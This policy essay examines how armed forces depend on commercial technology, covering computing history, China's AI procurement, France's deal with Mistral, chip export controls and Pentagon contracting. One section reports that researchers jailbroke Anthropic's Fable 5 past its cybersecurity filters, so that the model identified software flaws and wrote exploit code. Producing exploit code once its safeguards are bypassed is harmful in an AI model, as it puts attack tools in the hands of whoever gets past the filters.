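This supports the claim about supply, but only for some kinds of technology. The Soviet Union did well with nuclear weapons and submarines, which had almost no civilian market anywhere. A government can concentrate money and its best engineers on a few big projects like these, but it has a much harder time reproducing an industry that improves because thousands of businesses keep buying its products and asking for better ones.

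The comparison has obvious weaknesses, because the Soviet Union might have fallen behind in computing for other reasons. It was poorer than the United States, its planned economy was bad at making most things, and Western export controls limited what it could buy. Yet Goodman also points out that both militaries were drawing on the same civilian industry, most of it American. The Soviet armed forces therefore also depended on a healthy commercial sector, mainly that of the United States.

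### Does better technology win wars?

The F-117A, the first stealth combat aircraft, was one of the great successes of the 1991 Gulf War, and it could not have existed without computers. Goodman explains that engineers designed it using a large mainframe. Limits on computing power helped force them to concentrate on hiding the aircraft from certain radar frequencies, at the expense of its aerodynamics. The resulting shape was too unstable for a human pilot to keep in the air unaided, so on-board computers made thousands of small corrections a second, with three backups in case one failed. Manufacturers needed computer-controlled tools to make the parts precisely enough, and a flight program could take the aircraft to its target and back without the pilot's help.

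Other wars went less well for the side with the better equipment. In Vietnam, communist forces dug more than 200 miles of tunnels by hand around Cu Chi, and for years American technology could not deal with them. In 1982 Israel won one of the most one-sided air battles ever against Syria, then got stuck in a miserable occupation of Lebanon. American surveillance made the Gulf War battlefield more visible than any before it, but two years later American forces could not use it to find a few warlords in Somalia.

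Even the Gulf War victory owed a lot to luck. Iraq gave the United States months to set up its equipment and fix what did not work, and the Soviet Union let it use forces built for a world war. A bigger technological lead also doesn't guarantee a better result. Goodman adds that the gap was wider in Vietnam, Somalia and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, all of which the more advanced side lost.

A good reply to this list is that it contains only the wars that happened. If American weapons helped deter Soviet leaders from attacking Western Europe, that was the technology's greatest success, but it would not appear in a record of battles. Opponents also avoid tank battles they expect to lose, so the wars that do happen tend to be those in which advanced weapons help least. A country can also lose a war despite having excellent weapons. The United States left Somalia because Americans did not think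 it was worth many lives, and better sensors could not have changed that judgment.

The American wars of the following decades fit Goodman's view fairly well. He had expected the United States to be good at striking hard from a distance and bad at dealing with the aftermath. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then spent years fighting an insurgency. In 2001 they helped drive the Taliban from power in Afghanistan within months, but the Taliban retook power in 2021.

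Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a war between two large industrial armies. Ukraine relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for communications and on huge numbers of small drones, many of them built with Chinese civilian parts. Both helped it hold off a much larger enemy, but Russia adopted similar drones and neither side gained a lasting advantage from them. The war also bore out Goodman's warning about cheap weapons and expensive targets. He was thinking of the Falklands War, in which Argentina's Exocet missiles sank British ships. In April 2022 Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with two missiles.

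Ukraine also complicates the claim about supply, because it relied on other countries' commercial sectors. It had no equivalent of Starlink and at first made few drones. Its position is weaker than that of a country with its own industry, since it depends on foreign suppliers' willingness to provide the technology.

### When the military goes first

The military sometimes leads commerce in developing new technology. Stealth, satellite navigation and ARPANET all began with the Pentagon. *Defense Technology*, a US government account, traces this pattern to the years after the American Revolution, when the new government needed rifles and promoted the use of interchangeable parts.

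Stealth is the clearest case of demand-pull. Airlines have no use for it, because air traffic controllers need to see their aircraft. The design of the first stealth aircraft drew on Soviet scientific research that the Soviet Union had largely ignored. The United States had a pressing need for stealth, but Goodman suggests that the Soviet military had less use for it because its bombers faced very little American air defence.

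GPS and ARPANET were closer to public works. A private company in the 1970s would have had trouble raising the money for navigation satellites or charging for their signal. Goodman called both technologies the Pentagon's gifts to the world and could not imagine any other military playing such a role in creating something like the Internet.

Military money can start a technology when private returns are absent or too far off, but it is less clear that a military can keep one going alone. A technology's origin is also a poor guide to whether the military or the commercial sector will later depend on the other. The F-117A needed mainframes and precision tools, ARPANET became the Internet largely through civilian use, and the Army turned to commercial GPS receivers for the Gulf War. The market for integrated circuits also soon grew beyond its first government customers.

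### The example of electricity

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers an explanation for why a military would depend on civilian industry for computers but much less for submarines. It distinguishes most weapons technology from what economists call general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines, electricity and computers. A general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time and has many different uses in many industries. It also pays off fully only when people change other things to suit it. For example, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and the large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

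Ding and Dafoe expect such a technology to improve many military activities, some of them mundane, so its effects are hard to foresee. They also expect it to make the whole economy more productive, which lets a country produce more weapons. They expect the changes to armed forces to take decades, because organisations have to retrain people and rebuild their routines.

Electricity fits this description. Armies and navies used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing a ship's guns together, rather than for the electric death rays that writers in the late nineteenth century had expected. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who patented electrical devices and campaigned for their use, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. In American factories, electric motors rose from under 5% of installed power in 1899 to 55% in 1919, which made mass production possible.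 British aircraft makers used such methods and were building 30,000 planes a year by the end of the First World War, which Britain had entered with only 154. Military adoption was slow. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully into operations, partly because captains did not want people on shore giving them orders. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, arrived some sixty years after the first practical generators.

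Ding and Dafoe base their industrial dependency hypothesis on this pattern. It holds that a general-purpose technology most helps militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Civilians have far more uses for electricity than soldiers do, so most of the engineers, money and improvements are on the civilian side. The hypothesis goes against a common argument that commercial technology evens out the military balance because anyone can buy it, a possibility the political scientist Michael Horowitz had raised for AI. Ding and Dafoe answer that using electricity throughout an army is harder than buying a generator.

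They test the hypothesis on Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, paid for research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical technology. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian factories could not make replacements. At Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. German officers learned Russian marching orders from radio messages that the Russians lacked the skills to encrypt.

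Russia was behind Britain in most things, but its success with submarines suggests that neither poverty nor conservative officers explains its failure with electricity. Ding and Dafoe chose submarines for comparison because they were a new and disruptive weapon of the same period but not a general-purpose technology. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, the best of them as good as foreign ones, and used them effectively in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union was later also strong in submarines and had a similar weakness in computers.

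The test is clever but inconclusive, because general wealth could still explain most of the difference. Even a poor country can train the few hundred specialists a submarine fleet needs, while electrifying an army takes thousands of people and a great deal of equipment. A better test would compare two equally rich countries, only one of which had a strong industry in the new technology. The submarines also depended partly on civilian industry, because Russia relied on Germany for their engines.

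For AI, the theory predicts that autonomous weapons will matter less than many improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing combined. It also suggests that a military needs access to many ordinary AI engineers more than to a few star researchers. Counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, Ding and Dafoe guessed that the slow period could last until around the 2050s if AI followed the same path as electricity.

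That date now looks too late. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and train electricians, and an electric motor could not help with either. Current AI models can write much of the software that an organisation needs to use them. Ding and Dafoe themselves allowed that adoption might be speeding up. But armed forces still have to test and approve what they use, and a commander may dislike an AI system for the same reason that captains disliked the radio.

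Goodman noted that American businesses had invested $1.5 trillion in information technology over 15 years without a clear effect on productivity, and he saw equally uneven results in the military. Ding and Dafoe's theory would also partly explain these results, as part of the long delay before a general-purpose technology takes full effect.

### China's suppliers of military AI

China has a large and competitive civilian technology industry, which the Soviet Union lacked. Its leaders have been trying to connect that industry to the armed forces for decades. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned defence companies to make civilian goods. This policy is also called civil-military integration in English, although its main purpose was to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced its successor, military-civil fusion, in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy.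 Military-civil fusion is meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces and expose state-owned arms companies to some competition.

The best public evidence on China's military-civil fusion comes from procurement records. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices in which the Chinese military announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a portion by hand. They defined AI broadly, including drones, training simulators and data-processing systems. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, and credits a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company if the subsidiary names its parent.

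The table shows these repeat winners by type. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that does not report state ownership. The number of state-owned enterprises and their contract total are calculated from the study's other figures.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total recorded value | Average recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
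| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts but only about 26% of the money. The state companies that make China's radars, missiles and ships still get the large orders. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned electronics conglomerate, won 90 contracts, while the most successful nontraditional vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20. But all three types of supplier won between 61% and 63% of the contracts for which they are listed as bidders. This suggests real competition, although each notice names only the three best bids.

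Some nontraditional vendors are arms makers rather than civilian firms. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, makes combat drones. Its founder came from a state-owned aircraft design institute, and regional governments invested in it. It sold the TB-001 drone to the military's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a Chinese company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon. Tengden is evidence that China is widening its arms industry, but it is little help in judging whether the armed forces depend on companies with mainly civilian customers. Most nontraditional vendors are young and small. Two-thirds started after 2010, and more than 200 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have promised to invest.

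University contracts may be a better sign of civilian influence. Almost half of the research institutions' contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with long-standing military ties. But Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which won 15 contracts, and Tsinghua University, which won seven, are better known for civilian AI research. Some winners, such as East China Normal University, had few known links to defence. Its contract was for software to help unmanned vehicles make sense of their surroundings.

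The records cover only a small part of Chinese military AI. The 2,090 notices that state a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. The records also exclude secret contracts, which may well favour the established state companies. McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern, because China's private technology industry was growing quickly anyway.

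Other evidence suggests the Chinese military wants outside help. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the military's requests for proposals, which describe sensitive needs in surprising detail, including systems for recognising people by their walk and for making and detecting deepfakes. The military probably includes this detail to reach commercial companies that would not otherwise know what it wants. Chinese contractors have also built systems for the military around models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer that publishes its models' weights. The military can therefore depend on DeepSeek's research without buying anything from the company.

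### France and Mistral

France has a large arms industry and a much smaller commercial AI sector than the United States or China. Its leading AI developer is Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) says President Macron has treated the company as a standard-bearer for French innovation, but its models have generally trailed the best American ones. Most European countries have no AI developer that large.

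The French armed forces ministry set up AMIAD, an agency for defence AI, in May 2024 to take charge of projects that the services had been running separately. In its press dossier *L'IA enjeux de défense*, the ministry counted more than 400 possible uses of AI, ranging from simple ideas to working systems. Such a list looks like technology-push, since it starts with the tool and collects places to use it. The ministry signed a first cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025. At the same event, according to the ministry, the minister announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique and a programme to develop robots that operate in packs.

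A broader agreement followed on 16 December 2025. It runs for three years and lets all the armed forces use Mistral's models, software and services, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that it also covers public bodies under the ministry, such as the atomic energy commission. Mistral will adapt its models to defence data and run them on French infrastructure, so the ministry does not have to send secret data to a foreign company's servers.

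By October 2026 the work included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon, according to *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director. *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026) also mentions joint research on embedded systems, which run inside equipment without a distant data centre.

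The ministry does not rely on Mistral for everything. In December 2024 it opened GenIAl, an internal service for chat, translation and summaries. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* explains that ministry staff built it on the military's own network, partly to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. It uses models with published weights, which the staff replace as better ones come out. GenIAl passed 100,000 users in about a year, far faster than the US Navy adopted radio, though introducing a chatbot requires much less reorganisation than changing how a fleet takes orders.

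In June 2026 France declared defence AI an essential security interest, which under European law allows the ministry to bypass some ordinary purchasing rules. The Ministère des Armées, in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), said this could cut the time for some purchases from months to weeks and bring in start-ups more quickly. It said the change was needed to prepare for a possible high-intensity war by 2030. According to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026), the arms procurement agency was also rewriting its contract clauses that autumn because it wanted manufacturers to build systems open enough to accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD.

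With fewer commercial suppliers, the French government has had to do more itself. It has built its own service, gathered its own specialists, and tied much of its more ambitious work to one domestic company, Mistral. A ministry is a more important customer to Mistral than it would be to Google, which should give it more say over the product, but it has no comparable French developer to turn to if Mistral falls behind. The ministry can reduce this risk by downloading models with published weights from several countries, though those models also come from commercial research. Mistral, like its American competitors, also trains its models mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia. The ministry's stated aim is to control the dependencies it accepts, and it does not promise full independence.

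## Do limits on commercial exports weaken the armed forces?

The companies that sell chips and AI models to Western armed forces also sell them abroad, sometimes in rival countries. Governments restrict this trade through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sells certain products to certain buyers. Exporters have argued for decades that strict controls end up hurting their own country's military. Their argument has five steps:

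1. The armed forces rely on commercial firms for much of their advanced technology. (The Pentagon's dual-use strategy of the 1990s deliberately increased this reliance.)
2. Those firms pay for their research out of sales.
3. Many of those sales are abroad.
4. If the government blocks exports, the firms earn less and do less research.
5. The armed forces therefore end up with worse technology.

Supporters of controls reply that exports can strengthen rivals, because a foreign military can use a fast computer to design warheads or break codes. Military strength is relative, so they could be right even if all five steps hold. A sale might pay for a little extra research at home while giving the buyer something it badly needed.

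The dispute is therefore mostly about amounts. Exporters need to show that controls cause them to lose sales they cannot replace elsewhere. They also need to show that a company would respond by cutting research rather than payments to shareholders, and that the research would have benefited the military. Supporters of controls need to show that a rival's armed forces would gain something significant from the product and could not get it another way.

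Foreign substitutes matter to both sides of the debate. An American ban costs American companies money without keeping the machine from the buyer if a Japanese firm will sell the same one. When nobody else makes the machine, a ban can work for a time, but it gives the buyer a strong reason to develop its own.

### The case for fewer controls

In the 1980s the United States, Japan and most of NATO coordinated their controls on sales to the Soviet bloc through an informal committee called CoCom. NATO used technology to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger forces, and that technology came increasingly from commercial industry. *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a National Academies study of the controls, concluded that the West had to keep its own industry ahead and also deny the Soviet Union militarily significant technology.

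The panel recognised that these aims conflict. Beyond some point, controls would harm the West more than losing the technology would, but the panel doubted that anyone could say conclusively where that point was. It also worried that the damage might not show until it was irreparable. Companies, not the government, pay the direct costs of controls, so officials have less reason to consider those costs. A successor study, *Finding Common Ground* (1991), appeared as the Soviet bloc was breaking up. It favoured easing controls on civilian sales to the bloc when the West could verify how buyers used the goods.

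In *Control of Dual-Use Technologies*, a paper for a National Research Council volume, the General Electric executive Rittenhouse (1994) argued that civilian industry led in chips, computers and software because it could spread the cost of research over worldwide sales of televisions, games and cars. Rittenhouse thought the underlying technology would spread whatever governments did, and therefore argued that the United States should protect the technology's military applications by classifying them, and replace CoCom with a treaty that punished countries for spreading weapons.

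That advice suits radars, which take specialists years to build from commercial parts, better than it suits ordinary commercial computers, which a weapons laboratory can buy and use to run its own programs.

### The limit on computer speed

American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the design of the processors. In the early 1990s they classed anything above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration raised that threshold to 1,500 in 1994, and from 1996 it sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy almost any computer, while countries such as Iran could buy almost none. For China, Russia and others in the third group, exporters needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if it was civilian.

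As chips improved, commercial computers kept exceeding these limits. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls, so Apple advertised it surrounded by tanks. The government raised the civilian limit for the third group to 12,300 MTOPS that year, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, which was 27 times the limit six years earlier. The limits were also becoming easier to evade, because a laboratory could buy many machines that were each below the limit and connect them.

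Supporters of controls also had evidence. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to supplying another such laboratory. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring companies to notify the government before they shipped any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third group.

The administration justified raising the limits by saying that computers at the old limits had become so widely available that it could no longer control their export. GAO told Congress in *Export Controls* (2000) that it could not assess this claim because the government had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The government had also failed to specify which security interests the limits protected, or what a country such as China could do with a computer at each level of performance. Without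 knowing how much computing power each military task needed, nobody could show that a limit was too low or too high.

The Pentagon's own advisers were meanwhile leaning towards the exporters' view. In a task force report on globalisation and security, the Defense Science Board (1999) found that defence contractors were depending more on commercial business and arms exports as the Pentagon's budgets fell. The board thought the Pentagon could not reverse its reliance on commercial technology without giving up huge gains in capability. It expected America's future advantage to come from skill at combining widely available parts into military systems.

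The board warned that shutting American companies out of markets that foreign firms could serve would weaken the industries on which American military strength depended. This warning has much less force where no foreign firm has a comparable product. The task force included executives from General Dynamics and Raytheon, which had an interest in easier exports. But it also saw risks in trade. Its chairman, Donald Hicks, wrote that globalisation was putting "good enough" weapons within reach of potential enemies and gave North Korea's missiles as an example.

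### What happened to the computer industry

Specialist supercomputer makers struggled in the 1990s. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994 and Cray Computer in 1995, and Silicon Graphics bought the older Cray Research in 1996. Export controls were probably a minor cause of these troubles. Government laboratories had less money after the Cold War, and customers at home and abroad were switching to cheaper machines built from mass-produced processors.

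The wider American computer industry flourished. In 2000 American companies still built most of the world's 500 fastest computers, and Intel's processors were in most personal computers. The decline exporters had feared did not happen, but the government kept raising the limits before they could affect many sales, so this doesn't refute the exporters' argument.

China's supercomputers are a better example of what happens when controls tighten. In 2010 the Tianhe-1A, built by a Chinese military university, became the world's fastest computer using mostly American chips from Intel and Nvidia. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade the Tianhe-1A's successor. A year later a different Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. Exporters can argue that the ban cost Intel sales and encouraged a substitute, but Chinese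 engineers had been working on those processors for years before it. The American chips had also gone to a military university, exactly the kind of customer that worried officials.

### Nvidia's case for selling to China

The same dispute now centres on Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports to most of the world to keep foreign adversaries from getting advanced AI. Nvidia replied that the rule would not improve American security and risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

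Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, put less weight on research money than exporters had in the 1990s. He argued that AI systems around the world should run on American technology, and that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) summarises a similar argument from President Trump's adviser David Sacks, that Chinese companies have less incentive to make rival chips if Chinese developers depend on American ones.

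In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress called this a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy. The rule that followed in January barred sales for military use. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that exporters also had to describe how their customers would prevent military users from accessing the chips remotely.

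Checks on who buys AI chips cannot prevent indirect military use, because Chinese military contractors can build on models that civilian companies such as DeepSeek train and publish. This is a good reason to doubt that a government can sell chips to China's civilian industry without also benefiting China's armed forces.

Chinese companies wanted the H200 more than their government did. The companies had ordered about two million of the chips for 2026, worth $54 billion, but Beijing restricted imports to push them towards domestic chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). This weakens both Huang's and Sacks's positions, because American licences did not secure the sales and Beijing was trying to end the dependence that Sacks wanted to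 preserve. It also weakens the argument about lost revenue, because lifting American controls would recover only as much of the Chinese market as Beijing allowed.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

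### The rules in late 2026

Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits to China. The Commerce Department considers applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case. A company may export to China no more than half the computing power it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

A further rule, issued on 16 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre's owner later starts serving Chinese companies. It adds licence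 requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing limits on chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Like the old limits on computers, the new limit uses a numerical threshold that chip makers will probably overtake. But it counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, which makes it harder to evade by connecting smaller machines.

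### How much research would a lost market remove?

Customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for 20% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024, 19% in fiscal 2025 and 9% in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. These shares come from the sales figures in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. They show only roughly where the chips went, because a Chinese company may install its chips in another country.

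Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026 and spent $18.5 billion of it, or 8.6%, on research and development. If it had lost all $19.7 billion of its Chinese sales that year, the effect on research would have depended on how the company could have responded.

| Assumption | Research lost | Share of Nvidia's research |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers buy all the chips | None | 0% |
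| Nobody else buys them, and research stays at 8.6% of revenue | $1.7 billion | 9% |
| Nobody else buys them, and research absorbs the whole loss of gross profit (71% of sales) | $14.0 billion | 76% |

The third assumption is unrealistic for Nvidia, which returned $41.1 billion to its shareholders that year and could have reduced those payments first. It would be more realistic for a company with little spare profit and no easy way to borrow. The first assumption probably fits Nvidia best, because customers elsewhere have wanted more chips than it can supply.

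Nvidia's actual spending supports the same conclusion. Its sales to China fell by 21% between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, while its research spending rose by 43%. In August Nvidia (2026) reported research spending of $13.4 billion for the first half of fiscal 2027, up from $8.3 billion a year earlier, although its forecasts no longer assumed any sales of data-centre chips to China. Revenue for the following quarter was $115.8 billion, twice the year-earlier figure, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

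The better comparison is with what Nvidia would have spent on research if it could have sold freely in China. VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 earnings call gives Huang's estimate of that market as about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia had added all of that to its actual sales and spent its usual 8.6% of revenue on research, its research spending would have been $4.3 billion, or 23%, higher. That figure may be too high, because Huang had an interest in giving a high estimate and Nvidia might not have had enough chips to sell.

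The November rule could cost more than earlier controls. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia kept spending 7.5% of its revenue on research, as it did in the first half of fiscal 2027, its research spending would fall by $3.3–4.7 billion. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because the company had a backlog of orders.

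For now, the argument that lost exports lead to less research is weak in Nvidia's case. It would be stronger if demand for AI chips fell, because Nvidia would have trouble replacing its Chinese customers. The long-term risk is that Chinese chip makers, protected from Nvidia's competition at home, become good enough to compete with it in other countries.

### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

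In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which the company considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

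On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either version. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had got past its filters. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

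Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the government had made its own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He also said the order, like other letters of this type, did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The government could therefore restrict a product because of its military uses without a formal review by the Pentagon.

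Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the jailbreak narrow and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said that recalling models over such a finding would halt almost all new releases across the industry. In later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

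If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave foreign intelligence services only what they could get elsewhere. But the government may have had a broader concern, because Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5 and only Fable 5's safeguards kept users from the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a jailbreak eventually that worked for a wide range of tasks.

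*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both versions four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments.

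The order's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long held that using software over a network was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may have lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

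The June order took the models away from American users as well as foreign ones, whereas a ban on chip exports doesn't reduce the domestic supply of chips and may even increase it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The direct effect on the armed forces was probably small, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute over military uses of its models.

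The order lasted less than three weeks, so any harm to American developers probably came more from lost trust than from lost sales. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. If foreign customers switch suppliers for this reason, American developers could lose revenue long after the government lifts its controls. According to Mint, Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that similar restrictions could return and damage its reputation with customers.

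## What does the Pentagon buy from frontier AI developers, and on what terms?

The Pentagon pays frontier developers for access to their AI models, their engineers' time, and advice on how to use the technology. Most of this business dates from July 2025, when the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It keeps most of the terms secret. The terms that are known come from short press releases, passages OpenAI chose to publish, and more than 400 heavily redacted pages that reporters obtained through a lawsuit.

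### Routes to a contract

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's main buyer of frontier AI and is responsible for spreading AI and data analysis through the armed forces. It can sign some contracts without going through another agency's purchasing staff.

In an ordinary federal purchase, the agency advertises what it wants, lets any qualified company bid and compares the bids by announced criteria. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, the government's auditors. An other transaction agreement is not legally a procurement contract, so most of these rules do not apply. The company also avoids the government's cost accounting standards and can negotiate patent and data rights from scratch, which removes two obstacles that kept commercial firms away in the 1990s. The Pentagon must still hold a competition where practicable, but GAO will hear only a narrow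 range of protests over these agreements. If a company won its prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give it a production contract without another competition.

Congress and the public also learn less about these agreements. The Pentagon can put up to $500 million into a single one without notifying Congress, according to the news site Infobae, which summarised an October 2026 *Wired* investigation. Defence purchasing specialists warned that the lack of public reporting makes the real cost hard to establish. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the Pentagon to use methods that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes as faster but riskier.

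Tradewinds, a CDAO programme, offers another shortcut. Since November 2022 it has run an online marketplace where companies advertise AI and data products in videos of up to five minutes. According to its call for submissions, each video must define a problem, show how the product would help the military, explain what is new about it and describe the company's business model. Each month a panel scores the videos against standard criteria. If a product passes, any military buyer can negotiate with that company alone.

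The Pentagon treats the Tradewinds panel's review as the competition that the law requires, so the buyer does not have to hold another one. The buyer can then sign either an ordinary procurement contract or an other transaction agreement, according to the marketplace's customer handbook (Tradewinds (2023)). A company that gets an other transaction agreement this way skips both the bidding and most procurement rules.

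The review is a weak substitute for bidding. The panel decides whether a product has merit, not whether it is better or cheaper than a competitor's, and the videos may not include confidential prices. Outsiders cannot easily check the panel's choices because only people with a government or military email address can browse the marketplace. By September 2024, companies had submitted 967 products and 395 were available to buy, according to Tradewinds (2024).

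Tradewinds is quick. Buyers took an average of 51 days to make an award in fiscal 2024, and an official told *Wired* that some awards had since taken less than a week. Infobae puts the total value of awards at more than $3.26 billion by February 2026.

The marketplace's priorities have changed. Late in the Biden administration, they included products that promoted "a culture of responsible AI". The call for submissions that took effect in September 2025 listed "enhancing lethality", along with frontier AI and software to prevent accidents. That call predates the strategy memo that Hegseth signed in January 2026, which Infobae links to the current emphasis on lethality.

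It is unclear whether the frontier developers got their contracts through Tradewinds. Infobae reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part in the programme and have other transaction agreements with the CDAO, but none has confirmed that taking part led to its agreement.

### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under a contract, and it may commit far less. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) gave the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows" but did not name any particular task. In these workflows, a model carries out several steps of a task without a person directing each one.

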